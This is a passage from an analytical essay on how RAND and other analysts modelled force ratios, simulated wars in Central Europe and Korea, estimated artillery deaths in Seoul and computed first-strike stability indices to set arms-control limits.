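Suppose each side has 18 EDs and holds back the share used in the team's own examples, a third for the defender and a sixth for the attacker. The defender then has 6 EDs in reserve and 12 at the front, or 1.33 in each of the nine sectors. The attacker has 3 in reserve and 15 at the front. If it accepts being outnumbered 3 to 2 in the seven quiet sectors, it needs about 6.2 EDs there, which leaves 8.8 for the two main sectors. In each of those it has 4.4 EDs against 1.33, a ratio of 3.3 to 1.

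The table repeats the calculation for other plans. In the last row, the Pact has mobilised all 18 of its EDs, but only 12 of NATO's are in place.

| EDs in place, Pact against NATO | Main thrusts | Ratio on each main sector at first | Ratio after both commit reserves there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 against 18 | 1 | 5.9 | 1.5 |
| 18 against 18 | 2 | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| 18 against 18 | 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| 18 against 12 | 4 | 3.4 | 2.0 |

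Soviet military academies taught officers to seek a ratio of 3 or 4 to 1 in tanks on a main sector. An attacker at parity could reach that ratio on only one or two sectors, but an attacker with an advantage of 1.5 to 1 across the theatre could reach it on three or four. NATO might contain one or two breakthroughs with its reserves, but several at once would be much harder, and the attacker would keep a considerable advantage even after the reserves arrived.

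An attacker with equal forces must therefore break the line while the ratio is still above 3 to 1, because its advantage largely disappears once the defender has moved its reserves. The formula gives the same ratios for 18 EDs on each side as for 45, but the defender's line is thinner at 18 and likely to break sooner, which leaves less time to move reserves. With a third of the defender's force in reserve, each ED at the front covers 15 usable kilometres when the defender has 45 EDs, 25 when it has 27, and 37.5 when it has 18.

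The result also depends on whether the attacker expects a counterattack. If it doesn't, it can move more forces out of the quiet sectors. Accepting odds of 1 to 3 on those sectors instead of 2 to 3 raises the ratio in the two-thrust case from 3.3 to 4.5. By this reasoning, the static defences that some reformers wanted both alliances to adopt, because they could not threaten anyone, would make it safer for an attacker to concentrate its forces.

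### The war at 45, 36, 27 and 18 divisions

The team next ran the war in the RAND Strategy Assessment System (RSAS), a mixture of simulation and war game. RAND had developed it because existing models concentrated on weapons and included too little about strategy and command. Computer rules make the commanders' decisions where no human player does. The system treats a breakthrough as a separate kind of fighting. When the defender's line becomes too thin and its troops still try to hold their ground, the model changes from an assault to a pursuit. The defender's losses then rise sharply, and the attacker's speed depends on the terrain and the defender's air attacks instead of the force ratio. In one example the attackers moved slowly for several days and then advanced about 60 kilometres a day.

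For these runs, Davis and colleagues simplified the war and made most of the uncertain assumptions unfavourable to NATO. Both sides had generic forces of equal quality, ready on the first day of the war. The Pact attacked through the Dutch corps sector in the north, and in some runs through a German sector as well, and the team reported whichever plan went better for the Pact. The Pact accepted being outnumbered 2 to 1 in the quiet sectors. NATO spread its troops evenly, had no prepared defences, and reacted slowly. Neither side had aircraft. The team judged the result by how far the Pact advanced and whether that amounted to a strategic victory.

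In *Simulated Central Region Conflicts at Nominal Parity and Low Force Levels*, Wild, Howe and Davis (1989) found that the Pact had difficulty doing well when both sides had between 27 and 45 EDs. In the standard runs, NATO lost some ground but held at or east of the Weser, a river in northern West Germany. Under less pessimistic assumptions, it held near the border.

At 18 EDs each, the same defence collapsed. The Pact broke through at once, crossed the Rhine in about a week and reached the Low Countries within about three. NATO sent reinforcements to the threatened sector, but crowded roads and supply problems kept them from arriving in time.

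The team then changed NATO's plan but kept the force levels the same. In one run, NATO's troops fell back to the Weser from the start, delaying the enemy as they went. Because they didn't try to hold a line that was too thin, the Pact never broke through and had to keep mounting assaults. NATO used the week this gained to bring up reserves and prepare positions on the river, where it stopped the attack. By the thirtieth day, the Pact's losses had reduced it to about three-quarters of NATO's strength. In another run, NATO moved one extra division from its reserves into the main attack sector before the war began. It lost ground for two weeks but held in the border region, whereas without the extra division there it had lost the Rhine.

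Wild and colleagues' main finding about low force levels is that, as forces shrank, the outcome depended increasingly on assumptions about tactical skill, such as good intelligence, quick decisions and mobility. A treaty can't set equal ceilings on any of these. At 36 EDs, a slow commander could make mistakes and still have a line to fall back on, but at 18 EDs the same mistakes lost the war.

The simulation is weaker evidence for the figure of 27 than it may appear, because Davis had built the strong effect of density into the RSAS after studying the same Eastern Front battles that supported the calculation of the operational minimum. If the rule that triggers a breakthrough is wrong, both the calculation and the simulation will probably be wrong in the same direction. The main series also jumped from 27 to 18 EDs, so it does not show where in that interval the defence began to fail. Davis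 wrote in 1991 that government war games and other studies had since confirmed the team's principles. That support is more independent, but he gave no details of the games or studies.

### What the simulation could not represent

Models of the period generally treated war as a series of large battles of attrition, with armies moving forward and back like pistons. Davis and colleagues acknowledged that this approach suited low force levels badly. With fewer troops on the ground, attackers would try to avoid large battles, defenders would counterattack into the attackers' rear, and fighting would break out behind both fronts. They argued that the RSAS was still useful because once both sides had rushed their reserves to the main sectors, the fighting there would be as dense as in a larger war. For the days before that, the model's user set the maximum speed of the pursuit.

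Some of the omissions favour the attacker and others the defender. The runs left out NATO's air attacks and counterattacks, both of which might have helped it. But the successful retreat to the Weser depends on NATO carrying out a delaying operation, which the team calls notoriously difficult, and on the Pact not finding a way around the river defences. The team had not yet studied Soviet plans that relied on surprise and many small penetrations instead of massed forces. It also had not studied limited attacks, such as a quick seizure of Hamburg, which might succeed even where a full invasion would fail.

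A more basic problem with using any such run to set a limit is that simulated outcomes often change drastically after seemingly small changes in assumptions, as Davis (1988) found in *The Role of Uncertainty in Assessing the NATO/Pact Central Region Balance*. He considered this a true feature of war, not a fault in the models, and therefore rejected the idea of a "best-estimate" scenario. The low-level runs were also sensitive to assumptions. When the team assumed that NATO noticed the preparations, built defences and moved its reserves well, NATO often did well even against odds of 1.5 to 1. When a single sector gave way sooner than expected, or orders came late, the defence could collapse. An analyst setting a limit must therefore decide how many unfavourable assumptions the defender should be able to survive, as well as what counts as a successful defence.

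### Parity on the day war starts

The formula and the simulation both start from the force ratio in Central Europe on D-Day, whereas the CFE talks concerned the equipment each alliance held in peacetime between the Atlantic and the Urals. Davis and colleagues gave several reasons why equal peacetime holdings might not produce equal forces on D-Day. The Pact might mobilise faster, or bring in troops from elsewhere in Europe, or from Central Asia and the Far East, which the treaty would not cover. It might also cheat, or have better weapons and troops within the same totals.

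In one illustration, the Pact has more units that can mobilise quickly, so about a month after mobilisation begins it reaches a temporary advantage of 1.5 to 1 and attacks before NATO catches up. Pentagon analysts had long considered ratios below about 1.5 reasonably safe, but Davis and colleagues thought anything worse than 1.25 could be dangerous. They also thought odds of 1.5 to 1 would matter much more if both sides had first cut below the operational minimum. They therefore wanted "dynamic parity", a roughly equal balance in the theatre at each stage of mobilisation, as well as equality on paper.

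Their main proposal was to limit the total of active units and reserve units that could be ready quickly. They sketched a test in which a unit would count as highly ready if it met any of three conditions:

- it could take part in an attack within 60 days;
- its permanent staff exceeded 20% of its full strength;
- less than 90% of its equipment was in controlled storage.

The 60-day condition states the limit's purpose, but inspectors could seldom observe directly whether it was met. The authors imagined that proof of a violation might come from a stolen war plan. Inspectors could, however, count staff and stored tanks. To keep the remaining reservists from becoming ready in secret, the sketch also limited each to 30 days of training a year, with no more than 7 of those in the field, and barred them from training with highly ready units. The authors stressed that the numbers were illustrative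 and not based on deep analysis.

A second group of measures concerned what an invader needs more than a defender does. Davis and colleagues wanted both sides to move surplus artillery ammunition, bridging equipment and perhaps mobile air defences away from the front. They also wanted proportionately larger cuts in Soviet forces in Eastern Europe, and limits on exercises combining every kind of unit an invasion needs. An attacker would have to undo these measures before it could move, which would take time and be hard to explain as anything but preparation for an attack. NATO could use the warning to shift its reserves, and in the 18-ED runs moving one division early was enough to save the forward defence.

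Davis noted that these benefits hardly appeared in NATO's standard planning scenarios, and became visible only when analysts took the position of a Pact commander planning the invasion and worrying about what could go wrong. He also warned that some measures that seemed obviously good could weaken NATO. For example, equal withdrawals of foreign troops would move Soviet units back a few hundred kilometres but American units across an ocean.

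NATO could have pursued dynamic parity without an agreement by keeping more of its own forces ready. Davis and colleagues mention leaving more American troops in Europe, storing more equipment there for reinforcements, and buying more transport. Each of these would have cost money, reducing the savings that made cuts attractive.

### Limits on aircraft

The low-level runs had left out aircraft. In 1989 the two alliances were close to agreement on ground forces but far apart on which planes to count, and for a time this disagreement threatened to block the whole treaty. The commander of US air forces in Europe asked RAND how much the difference mattered. *Methodology for Examining Effects of Arms Control Reduction on Tactical Air Forces* (Kelley, 1993) describes how RAND used another of its theatre war models to answer the question.

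The simulated campaign lasted 20 days, after 15 days of mobilisation for the Pact and 10 for NATO. French ground forces stayed in reserve throughout, and French aircraft joined about halfway through. Kelley measured the defended area lost, which was the territory behind NATO's forward screening zone that the Pact held on day 20. With the forces of 1989, the Pact took half of West Germany and was still advancing. When both sides' ground forces were cut to a common level 10% below NATO's, NATO lost about a quarter as much defended territory, even though the analysts had redesigned the attack to take as much ground as possible. The Pact's advance had stopped, and the balance on the ground had moved in NATO's favour.

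Kelley then added the rival proposals for aircraft. Before any cuts, the Pact had about 13,700 planes in the treaty area and NATO about 7,000, a ratio of 2 to 1.

| Proposal | Planes covered | Common ceiling | Ratio of all planes afterwards, Pact to NATO |
|---|---|---|---|
| NATO | All combat-capable planes | 5,700 | 1.0 |
| Pact, original | Ground-attack fighters only | 1,500 | 3.5 |
| Pact, modified | All except trainers, medium bombers and Soviet home-defence interceptors | 4,700 | 2.1 |
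| Kelley's compromise | All except some basic trainers, some naval attack planes and the interceptors | About 5,000 | 1.3 |

The final ratios differ greatly, but the territory lost stayed within about 30% of the result with ground cuts alone. Kelley's compromise did almost as well as NATO's proposal because the planes it exempted played no part in the simulated campaign. NATO could therefore make concessions on aircraft to secure the cuts in tanks and artillery, which mattered far more.

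Aircraft still mattered in the model. When Kelley removed all of NATO's planes and left the Pact's in place, NATO lost far more ground. The differences between the proposals were small because both sides kept large air forces under all of them, and because the model gave Pact planes rather poor weapons for attacking ground targets. Equal ground forces also made the simulated front very stable, so modest changes in air forces could not change the outcome. Kelley expected such changes to matter more after deeper cuts in ground forces, because aircraft can reach a threatened sector faster than any division. A concession in the air that was harmless at 36 EDs might therefore be dangerous at 18.

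Kelley's campaign and the RSAS runs both found that the Pact would have poor prospects if the two sides had equal ground forces slightly below NATO's existing level. They used different models and treated air power in opposite ways. But both came from RAND and scored ground forces in equivalent divisions, so they would share any error in that scale.

### Half the first CFE levels

RAND recommended deeper cuts after the Pact began to dissolve in late 1989. Davis had concluded from the earlier work on deep cuts that a second treaty could go about 30% below NATO's proposal for the first, roughly to the operational minimum. *Planning for Long-Term Security in Central Europe* (Davis and Howe, 1990) proposed cutting forces to about 50% of the first treaty's levels. When Davis reprinted the summary a year later, the figure was 60%. If NATO's 40 EDs fell by a tenth under the first treaty and then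 by half, about 18 would remain, the level at which the forward defence had collapsed in the simulation.

Davis and Howe assumed a changed political map, in which Soviet troops had left Eastern Europe, a united Germany belonged to NATO, and Poland, Czechoslovakia and Hungary were independent. A Soviet attack on Western Europe would then have to cross several hundred kilometres of probably hostile territory. The distance would rule out a surprise attack and give NATO time to correct a slow mobilisation or an underestimate of the enemy's strength. It would also expose the invader's supply lines to air attack. NATO had lost the earlier runs because its reserves arrived too late, and a buffer zone would give them time to arrive. Davis and Howe argued that without a buffer zone there might be no pair of force levels at which both sides were secure, because whichever side struck first could gain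 too much.

They made the proposal conditional on cuts and restrictions on forces outside the treaty area, which they thought would probably mean negotiating about navies as well. They also wanted East and West to guarantee the security of the buffer states, which would be neutral and armed for their own defence. Deterring rearmament would become a separate task, because a few extra divisions matter more when forces are small.

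In his work on deep cuts, Davis had also warned against simply shrinking the existing army. NATO assigned each national corps its own strip of the front, an arrangement officers called the layer cake. At half strength, every strip would be too thinly defended, and no commander would have many troops to send to a strip under attack. Davis and colleagues thought a small force would need a large mobile reserve and a single chain of command, with permission to give up ground for a time and then counterattack. Many West Germans opposed any plan to give up ground because it would be West German territory. The safe ceiling therefore depended on political decisions within NATO that no treaty with the Soviet Union could settle.

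The danger might recede again at some even lower force level. Davis and colleagues point out that if each side had one soldier, either could march as far as it liked but couldn't conquer anything, because an invader needs troops to hold territory as well as to win battles. Davis called the level below which lasting conquest becomes impossible the "offensive minimum". The team listed its size as a question for further study. Without that figure, nobody could say how wide the risky range below 27 EDs was, or whether 18 EDs was near the top or bottom of it.

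The first treaty soon showed why Davis and Howe had insisted on limits outside the area it covered. During the talks, the Soviet Union moved large amounts of equipment from Central Europe to the far side of the Urals, where the Soviets no longer had to destroy it. Davis thought NATO's failure to prevent this was the treaty's biggest problem. The weapons did not count against the Soviet ceilings, and a later government could bring them back.

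## Simulated arms-control measures in Korea

Davis and Howe thought that very deep cuts would be safe in Europe only with a buffer several hundred kilometres wide. Korea has no room for one. The demilitarised zone extends 2 kilometres on each side of the ceasefire line, and Seoul's northern edge is about 30 kilometres from North Korean territory. In RAND's European simulations, NATO could fall back for a week and still recover, but a South Korean army that did the same would probably lose Seoul.

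The two Korean governments discussed arms control seriously in 1991 and 1992. The South wanted to begin with confidence-building measures, such as advance notice of exercises, while the North wanted to begin with cuts. Han, Davis and Darilek (2000) recount in *Time for Conventional Arms Control On the Korean Peninsula* that the North proposed lowering forces in stages from 300,000 soldiers to 100,000, with American troops leaving in proportion. Analysts in the two countries had not systematically worked out how any of these measures would affect the military balance.

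### Four packages and a one-day attack

*Designing and Evaluating Conventional Arms Control Measures* (Han, 1993), a RAND study, used both judgement and simulation to evaluate measures for Korea. Han drew three tests that need no model from earlier negotiations in Korea and Europe: whether a measure would be legally binding, whether the parties could verify it, and whether they could negotiate it. The fourth test was a simulated one-day surprise attack by North Korea. Han compared how far the North would penetrate with and without each measure, and counted a measure as stabilising if it reduced the penetration.

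Han applied the tests to four packages. RAND's summary of the study gives the direction of the effects but no distances.

| Package | Effect on stability | Inspection needed |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence- and security-building measures | May reduce it | Light |
| Non-deployment zone, deeper on the North's side | Increases it | Intrusive |
| Smaller US–South Korean exercises, fewer North Korean forces near the border | May reduce it if only the exercises shrink | Light for the exercises |
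| Cuts in South Korean, US and North Korean forces | Increases it when the North cuts | Intrusive |

The measures that did most to stop the attack were therefore the hardest to check. An outsider can usually tell whether a large exercise took place, because large troop movements are hard to hide. Inspectors have to repeatedly search places that an army wants to keep secret to confirm that a strip of hilly country contains no guns. If negotiators start with the measures that are easiest to verify, they may spend years on ones that leave the invasion force where it was.

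Some of those measures could make matters worse. Team Spirit was an annual exercise of American and South Korean forces, and cancelling it would not move any North Korean units. Wendt (1993), in *U.S. Conventional Arms Control for Korea*, a RAND study for the US Army, points out that the South exercised more than the North, so a badly designed limit could mainly damage the South's readiness. Washington and Seoul cancelled Team Spirit in 1992 to encourage the North to cooperate on nuclear inspections. They resumed it in 1993 when the North refused the inspections, and gave it up in 1997 without a matching concession, whereas Han had recommended tying each side's concessions tightly to the other's.

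The ranking also depends partly on the length of the simulated war. In a one-day attack, divisions stationed far from the border have little effect, as do American reinforcements that need weeks to cross the Pacific. A pullback therefore looks very effective, while a cut in the North's rear forces would show little benefit. A simulation lasting a month, like RAND's European runs, might rank the same measures differently. One day was still a reasonable choice if the main fear was a rapid advance on Seoul. Han and colleagues wrote in 2000 that a full-scale invasion would be doomed, but that the North might capture or besiege the capital and then bargain from strength.

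### Equal ceilings on three weapons

Wendt assumed a similar attack. Massed artillery and infantry would break the South's forward defences, and mechanised brigades would drive through the gaps before South Korean reservists were in place. The brigades would then try to seize the ports and airfields that American reinforcements needed. This plan depended on artillery, infantry, tanks and armoured personnel carriers. The North had about 14,000 artillery pieces, about 8,000 of them positioned for an attack at short notice.

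Wendt proposed equal ceilings on artillery, tanks and armoured carriers, with American weapons in Korea counted toward the South's total. The United States would first decide how many weapons it wanted to keep in Korea, then remove the rest in step with the North's cuts. The table follows Wendt's example for tanks, in which the United States wants to keep 100.

| Stage | North Korea | South Korea | US in Korea | Ratio, North to allies |
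|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3,200 | 1,750 | 150 | 1.7 |
| North has given up half its advantage | 2,525 | 1,750 | 125 | 1.3 |
| Parity | 1,850 | 1,750 | 100 | 1.0 |
| After a final cut of about 10% by both Koreas | 1,675 | 1,575 | 100 | 1.0 |

The North would give up 1,525 tanks, the South 175 and the United States 50. Each American withdrawal would come only after a North Korean one, so the allies would lose little if the North stopped halfway.

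Wendt set the figure of 1,675 tanks without using a combat model. In terms of the formula A = r × D, Wendt set r at 1 and took D from the number of tanks the allies already had, minus a South Korean cut that was "probably necessary for political reasons". Wendt did not test whether the defence would hold at that level, or whether it might hold against more tanks.

The choice of which forces to count was also political. Wendt's main aim was to preserve an American presence in the region. If the two Koreas agreed on equal ceilings that ignored American forces, Americans might conclude that those forces were no longer needed. *Korean Arms Control*, a Kansas State University thesis, instead recommended withdrawing American ground forces and nuclear weapons as a gesture to reduce tension, since the South could not use them as bargaining chips. Such disagreements directly affect the numbers. CSIS's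 *The Korean Military Balance* concludes that no single balance can serve for arms control until the parties decide which forces and issues to address.

Wendt also considered how easily each limit could be inspected. Wendt rejected limits on manpower because the Vienna talks had shown how hard soldiers are to count, and limits on modernisation because the parties would argue over when a replacement becomes a new weapon. For tanks, artillery and armoured carriers, the CFE negotiators had already worked out definitions and inspection procedures. Wendt left infantry for a later agreement, although it was critical to the attack Wendt feared, so the North could have met the ceilings on all three types of equipment and kept its full advantage in soldiers.

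Han simulated only an attack by the North, so the test could not show what a measure would do to the North's own security. Wendt considered this more directly, noting that North Korean planners had just watched the United States build up a huge force in Saudi Arabia before attacking Iraq in 1991, and might fear the same in Korea. Under equal ceilings that included aircraft and attack helicopters, the United States could not build up such a force without breaking the treaty, but it could still reinforce the South after an attack. Wendt doubted that this and some security guarantees would win the North's agreement, and expected that the allies would also have to offer political and economic incentives.

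### Moving forces back

Han and Wendt disagreed most about zones that would thin out forces near the border. Wendt thought these zones would give more warning of an attack, but that the North would keep its larger army and could bring it forward again. The South would also have to thin its own defences in front of Seoul. Wendt therefore wanted zones only as an addition to equipment cuts.

Han and colleagues answered the second objection with unequal withdrawal distances from Han's 1993 study. The North would pull back 40 to 50 kilometres from the demilitarised zone and the South 20 to 30. Even so, a 30-kilometre withdrawal would put the South's defenders close to the edge of the capital.

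The proposal would reduce the threat from artillery more than the threat from tanks. A tank column that met no resistance could drive 50 kilometres in a few hours, so the distance would delay an attack mainly if somebody noticed the column and the defender reacted. But according to *Lost Seoul?* (Anderson and Press, 2025), the North's heaviest guns and rocket launchers can fire about 60 kilometres at most. If they were kept 40 kilometres behind the zone, they would be about 70 kilometres from Seoul's nearest districts, and the North would have to move them closer before it could shell the city.

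To make the pullback easier to check, Han and colleagues wanted inspectors to watch the likely invasion routes for large formations rather than do detailed "bean counting". The two sides would also agree on lines that large forces must not cross, and treat a crossing as possible grounds for war. This would ease the conflict in Han's earlier results, because an army preparing to invade must eventually use the roads. It would work less well for artillery. Anderson and Press report 170 to 200 hardened artillery sites within 60 kilometres of Seoul, about a third of them with shelters dug into hillsides. A battery of five or six guns already hidden there would not need to pass an inspector.

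In 2018 the two Koreas agreed on a much milder separation. Han (2019), in *Conventional Arms Control on the Korean Peninsula*, describes a ban on artillery drills and field manoeuvres within 5 kilometres of the ceasefire line, along with no-fly zones and buffer zones at sea. The agreement did not limit the number of troops or weapons. The no-fly zones were equally deep on both sides, and critics in Seoul objected that this hurt the South more, since the South and the United States relied on better air reconnaissance to offset the North's artillery. Han thought the claim that the South had disarmed itself was exaggerated, because the limits constrained both armies.

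Each side also closed 11 guard posts inside the demilitarised zone. That left about 150 on the North's side and 50 on the South's, so equal removals raised the ratio of Northern to Southern posts from about 2.6 to 3.0. By late 2019 the two sides had not formed the joint committee meant to settle the details, and Han was still calling for a body to verify compliance. The agreement collapsed after nuclear talks between the United States and North Korea failed in 2019. *核軍縮への道を切り開く* ("Opening a Path to Nuclear Disarmament"), a paper on the website of Hiroshima Prefecture, reports that confidence-building in Korea has since lost credibility.

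### A newer estimate of the threat to Seoul

The inputs to all these proposals are now outdated. By the late 1990s, several independent analysts had concluded that South Korean and American forces could stop a North Korean invasion. The gap between the two sides has widened since. Anderson and Press describe a North Korean army with obsolete equipment, little fuel for training and sick soldiers even in front-line units. Wendt's equal ceiling of 1,675 tanks would now give the allies a large advantage in quality.

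Many people still believe that North Korea's artillery could destroy Seoul. American officials have warned of 250,000 casualties, and other estimates are as high as 300,000 deaths within days. Anderson and Press tested this belief with a model that simulates an artillery attack minute by minute. Its three parts simulate the North's fire, the allies' return fire and the movement of civilians into shelter.

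The North has more than 21,000 artillery pieces, but only the Koksan gun and a 240-millimetre rocket launcher can reach Seoul. Anderson and Press start with 432 of each. They assume that 70% are near the border, two-thirds of those are opposite Seoul, and 80% of those work, which leaves about 162 of each type.

They then estimate how many people each shell kills by assuming that it kills 10% of those within 10 metres. In a neighbourhood with 31,862 people per square kilometre, about ten people are that close, so each shell kills one person on average. Fewer people are exposed as the attack continues, because a third of the population has reached shelter after 10 minutes and two-thirds after 20. The allies begin firing back after 10 minutes if they are already on alert. Each guided rocket has a 67% chance of disabling a gun shelter, so two rockets have an 89% chance.

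In the case Anderson and Press find most plausible, the North attacks during a crisis. A quarter of its shells fail to explode, its crews work slowly, and its units stop fighting after losing 75% of their weapons. About 2,600 people die in Seoul, most of them in the first few minutes. If the North's weapons and soldiers perform normally, about 3,600 die. A surprise attack with normal performance kills about 4,600.

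To test how much these results depend on their assumptions, Anderson and Press ran a Monte Carlo simulation, repeating each case 10,000 times with randomly chosen values for 35 inputs. In the most plausible case, 90% of the runs gave between 470 and 3,887 deaths. That range is only as reliable as the limits they chose for each input. It may also be too narrow if the inputs vary together, as they might if poor training affected the North's speed, accuracy and maintenance.

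The lethal radius of a shell affected the estimate more than any other input. Deaths rise with the square of the radius, so using 12 metres instead of 10 raises the total by 44%. Anderson and Press chose 10 metres as a cautious figure, since eight historical cases of shelling and bombing in cities gave values from 3 to 5.7 metres. Roger Cavazos's *Mind the Gap Between Rhetoric and Reality* (2012) estimated around 30,000 deaths from an attack on Seoul, and assumed that a shell kills everyone within 12 metres. At the population density above, that means about 14 deaths per shell instead of one. This assumption could account for most of the gap between the two totals, although the allies have also improved their weapons since 2012.

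### What the new figure would do to a limit

Suppose negotiators wanted to cap the North's long-range artillery so that an attack on Seoul would kill no more than 1,000 people. The North has about 324 usable weapons in range. Most deaths come from the first volley, before return fire can have much effect, so we can reasonably assume that deaths fall roughly in proportion to the number of weapons. The table treats each estimate as the death toll from the same 324 weapons.

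| Estimate used | Deaths from 324 weapons | Weapons allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Cavazos | 30,000 | 11 |
| Anderson and Press, high end of the 90% range | 3,887 | 83 |
| Anderson and Press, main estimate | 2,573 | 126 |
| The same, with a lethal radius of 5.7 metres | 836 | 324 |

The limit ranges from almost total removal to no cut at all, though the standard of safety is the same in every row.

In a matched reduction, the South must make concessions to get the more cautious limit based on the old figure. To persuade the North to give up 97% of these weapons, Seoul might offer large cuts of its own or the departure of American troops. On the newer estimate, those concessions would be far larger than necessary. An agreement could let the parties revise the ceiling as estimates change, but the South could not easily reverse its concessions. Han and colleagues warned that any change to American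 ground forces would probably be irreversible.

The newer estimate covers only deaths in Seoul from conventional explosives, leaving out the wounded and the towns nearer the border. Chemical shells would kill many more people, and a limit on guns does not restrict what they fire. Anderson and Press also estimated that about 300 more people would die if half of the buried shelters withstood the allies' rockets and heavier weapons took eight hours to destroy them.

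Their results also suggest that the South or the United States might attack first in a crisis, a case that Han's simulation did not cover. An allied strike on the guns before they fired would reduce deaths in Seoul from about 2,600 to 700, which gives the allies a strong reason to strike if they think war is coming. The North might then use nuclear weapons, because its conventional forces could collapse within hours. Pulling the guns out of range would weaken the allies' reason to strike first, as long as they stayed there. If the North began moving the guns forward during a crisis, the allies would have to decide within hours whether to attack them on the road.

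## Nuclear exchange calculations and warhead limits

In a crisis over Korea, either side might attack because it expects the other to. The same fear shaped nuclear arms control during the Cold War. The economist Thomas Schelling recalls in the foreword to Colby and Gerson's *Strategic Stability* (2013) that most analysts of the time began with the worry that nuclear weapons might give an enormous advantage to the side that started a war. For this reason the United States kept some bombers in the air, retired missiles that took longer to fuel than a Soviet missile took to arrive, and put other missiles on submarines.

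Analysts soon tried to calculate the size of the advantage. *Stability* (1958), a US government paper, used a mathematical model of a surprise attack and the retaliation that would follow to estimate how much protection different inspection systems would give. Later exchange models have the same two stages.

### A first strike and the reply

Gregory Canavan of Los Alamos National Laboratory sets out a simple version in *Costs of Strikes Between Vulnerable Missile Forces* (Canavan, 1997). The example below applies his equations to invented numbers. Each side has 500 missiles in silos, with three warheads on each, and another 500 warheads on submarines that the enemy cannot find, for a total of 2,000 warheads per side.

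The attacker divides its warheads between the enemy's silos and its "value targets", such as ports and airfields. Suppose it fires two warheads at each of the 500 silos, which leaves 1,000 for value targets. If each warhead has a 60% chance of destroying a silo, the chance that a silo survives both is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. The defender is left with 80 silo missiles carrying 240 warheads, plus 500 warheads on submarines. It fires all 740 at value targets, since it has no reason to hit empty silos.

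The last step turns warheads into damage. Canavan assumes that each extra warhead destroys less than the one before, so that W warheads destroy a share

1 − e^(−W/1000)

of the value targets in a country that has about 1,000 of them. The defender loses 63% of its value targets and the attacker 52%.

### The stability index

Is a difference of 11 percentage points enough to tempt anyone? Kent, DeValk and Thaler (1988), in *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability*, proposed a way to measure the temptation. They call a balance stable if neither superpower thinks the other has a motive to strike first in a crisis. Let a be the damage a side suffers, b the damage it inflicts, and w the weight it gives to hurting the enemy. Its cost is

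C = a − w × b + w.

The final w keeps the cost from falling below zero. The analyst works out C₁, the cost of striking first, and C₂, the cost of striking second, and does the same for the other side, marked with a prime. The index is

I = (C₁/C₂) × (C₁′/C₂′).

At 1, neither side gains by going first. The closer the index is to 0, the stronger the incentive to strike.

Suppose w is 0.3, and whoever strikes first suffers 70% damage and inflicts 90%. The cost of striking first is 0.7 − 0.27 + 0.3, or 0.73, and the cost of striking second is 0.9 − 0.21 + 0.3, or 0.99. Each side's ratio is 0.73/0.99, and the product of the two ratios is about 0.54. That looks like a considerable incentive to strike first, although each country suffers at least 70% damage whichever goes first.

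The next table shows the index for the force of 2,000 warheads and for two ways of cutting it by a quarter. In each case, the attacker fires two warheads at each silo.

| Forces on each side | Warheads | First strike on value targets | Retaliation | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original force | 2,000 | 1,000 | 740 | 0.67 |
| Submarines scrapped | 1,500 | 500 | 240 | 0.39 |
| One warhead removed from each silo missile | 1,500 | 500 | 660 | 1.47 |

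If both sides scrap their submarines, the incentive to strike first grows, whereas removing one warhead from each silo missile makes striking first worse than waiting. Two warheads fired at a silo destroy an average of 2.5 enemy warheads if its missile carries three, but only 1.7 if it carries two. If the attacker chooses the split that minimises its own cost, the figures in the last column change but stay in the same order.

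In their main finding, Kent and colleagues judged that the superpowers' forces in 1988 were not unduly unstable, and that cutting numbers alone would do little to improve stability and might reduce it. The kind of weapon and how well its base protected it affected stability more than the total number of weapons did, so they wanted any reduction to come with better basing.

Very deep cuts are harder to judge. In Canavan's calculations, a side with 1,000 three-warhead missiles has a much stronger incentive to strike than a side with 1,000 single-warhead missiles, but at 100 missiles each the difference almost disappears. Canavan attributes this to the attacker's freedom to aim at targets other than silos. The formula also contributes, because when neither side can do much damage, both costs are close to w and their ratio is close to 1, however vulnerable the missiles are. With 100 three-warhead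 missiles in silos and no submarines, the index is 0.70, higher than for the original force of 2,000 warheads, but only 48 warheads survive to retaliate, too few for a government that thinks it needs 100 for deterrence to feel safe.

Canavan admits that the choice of index is partly arbitrary. American analysts mostly used the ratio or the difference between the costs of striking first and striking second. Some Russian analysts, and those who worked from mutual assured destruction, used only the cost of striking second and got very different results. Two delegations could therefore agree on every number in the exchange and still disagree about whether a proposed cut would make war less likely.

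### Missile defences

A defence that can stop a fixed number of warheads is more useful against a weakened retaliation than against a full first strike. Suppose each side can stop 200 of the warheads heading for its value targets. For the force without submarines, the first strike falls from 500 warheads to 300, but the retaliation falls from 240 to 40. The index drops from 0.39 to 0.23. The same defence lowers the original force's index by less, from 0.67 to 0.58.

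Kent and Thaler (1990) reached a similar conclusion in a fuller analysis, *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*. Nationwide missile defences on either side would generally erode stability if they competed with the other side's missiles. A smaller defence might be able to handle an accidental launch or an attack by a third country without tempting anyone to strike first, but the first phase of the planned American system seemed larger than that. Kent and Thaler also thought that any move to a world dominated by defences would require both sides to keep effective bombers, which missile defences do not stop.

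### What a rival cannot check

The outcome of the exchange depends on several quantities that warhead counts do not include. The next table varies them for the original force. Both sides have 2,000 warheads in every row.

| Change on both sides | Retaliation | Index |
|---|---|---|
| None | 740 | 0.67 |
| Each warhead has an 80% chance of destroying a silo | 560 | 0.45 |
| Half of the defender's submarine warheads are in port or easy to track | 490 | 0.37 |
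| Both of the above | 310 | 0.20 |
| The defender launches its silo missiles before the attack arrives | 2,000 | 2.10 |

A rival can watch missile tests and photograph submarines in port, but it cannot confirm how accurate the missiles would be in a war or whether the other navy has secretly learned to track its submarines. An improvement in accuracy or tracking could undermine stability more than a large number of hidden warheads.

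Launch on warning, in the last row, has the best index but may be the most dangerous policy. A country with this policy has only minutes to decide whether a warning is real, and the index does not account for false alarms.

The weight w is even harder to observe, since it exists only in leaders' minds. It hardly affects the index, but it can matter a lot if the analyst compares a first strike with doing nothing, as Canavan (2001) did in *Analysis of Decisions in Multilateral Engagements*. In the formula above, each side has a cost of w if neither attacks. For the 1,500-warhead force without submarines, when w is 0.3, a first strike has a cost of 0.40 and peace has a cost of 0.30, so neither side attacks. When w is 0.6, the cost is 0.58 for a first strike and 0.60 for peace, which makes attacking slightly better. Yet the stability index rises from 0.39 to 0.44, which would indicate a safer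 balance.

Canavan modeled forces like those of the United States and Russia as they were reduced in stages from more than 8,000 warheads on each side to 300. One side had 40% of its submarines at sea and the other had 10%. With w at 0.6, the side with more submarines at sea would have gained by striking first at every stage, if it could be sure of going first. The other side, knowing this, had a reason to strike first itself.

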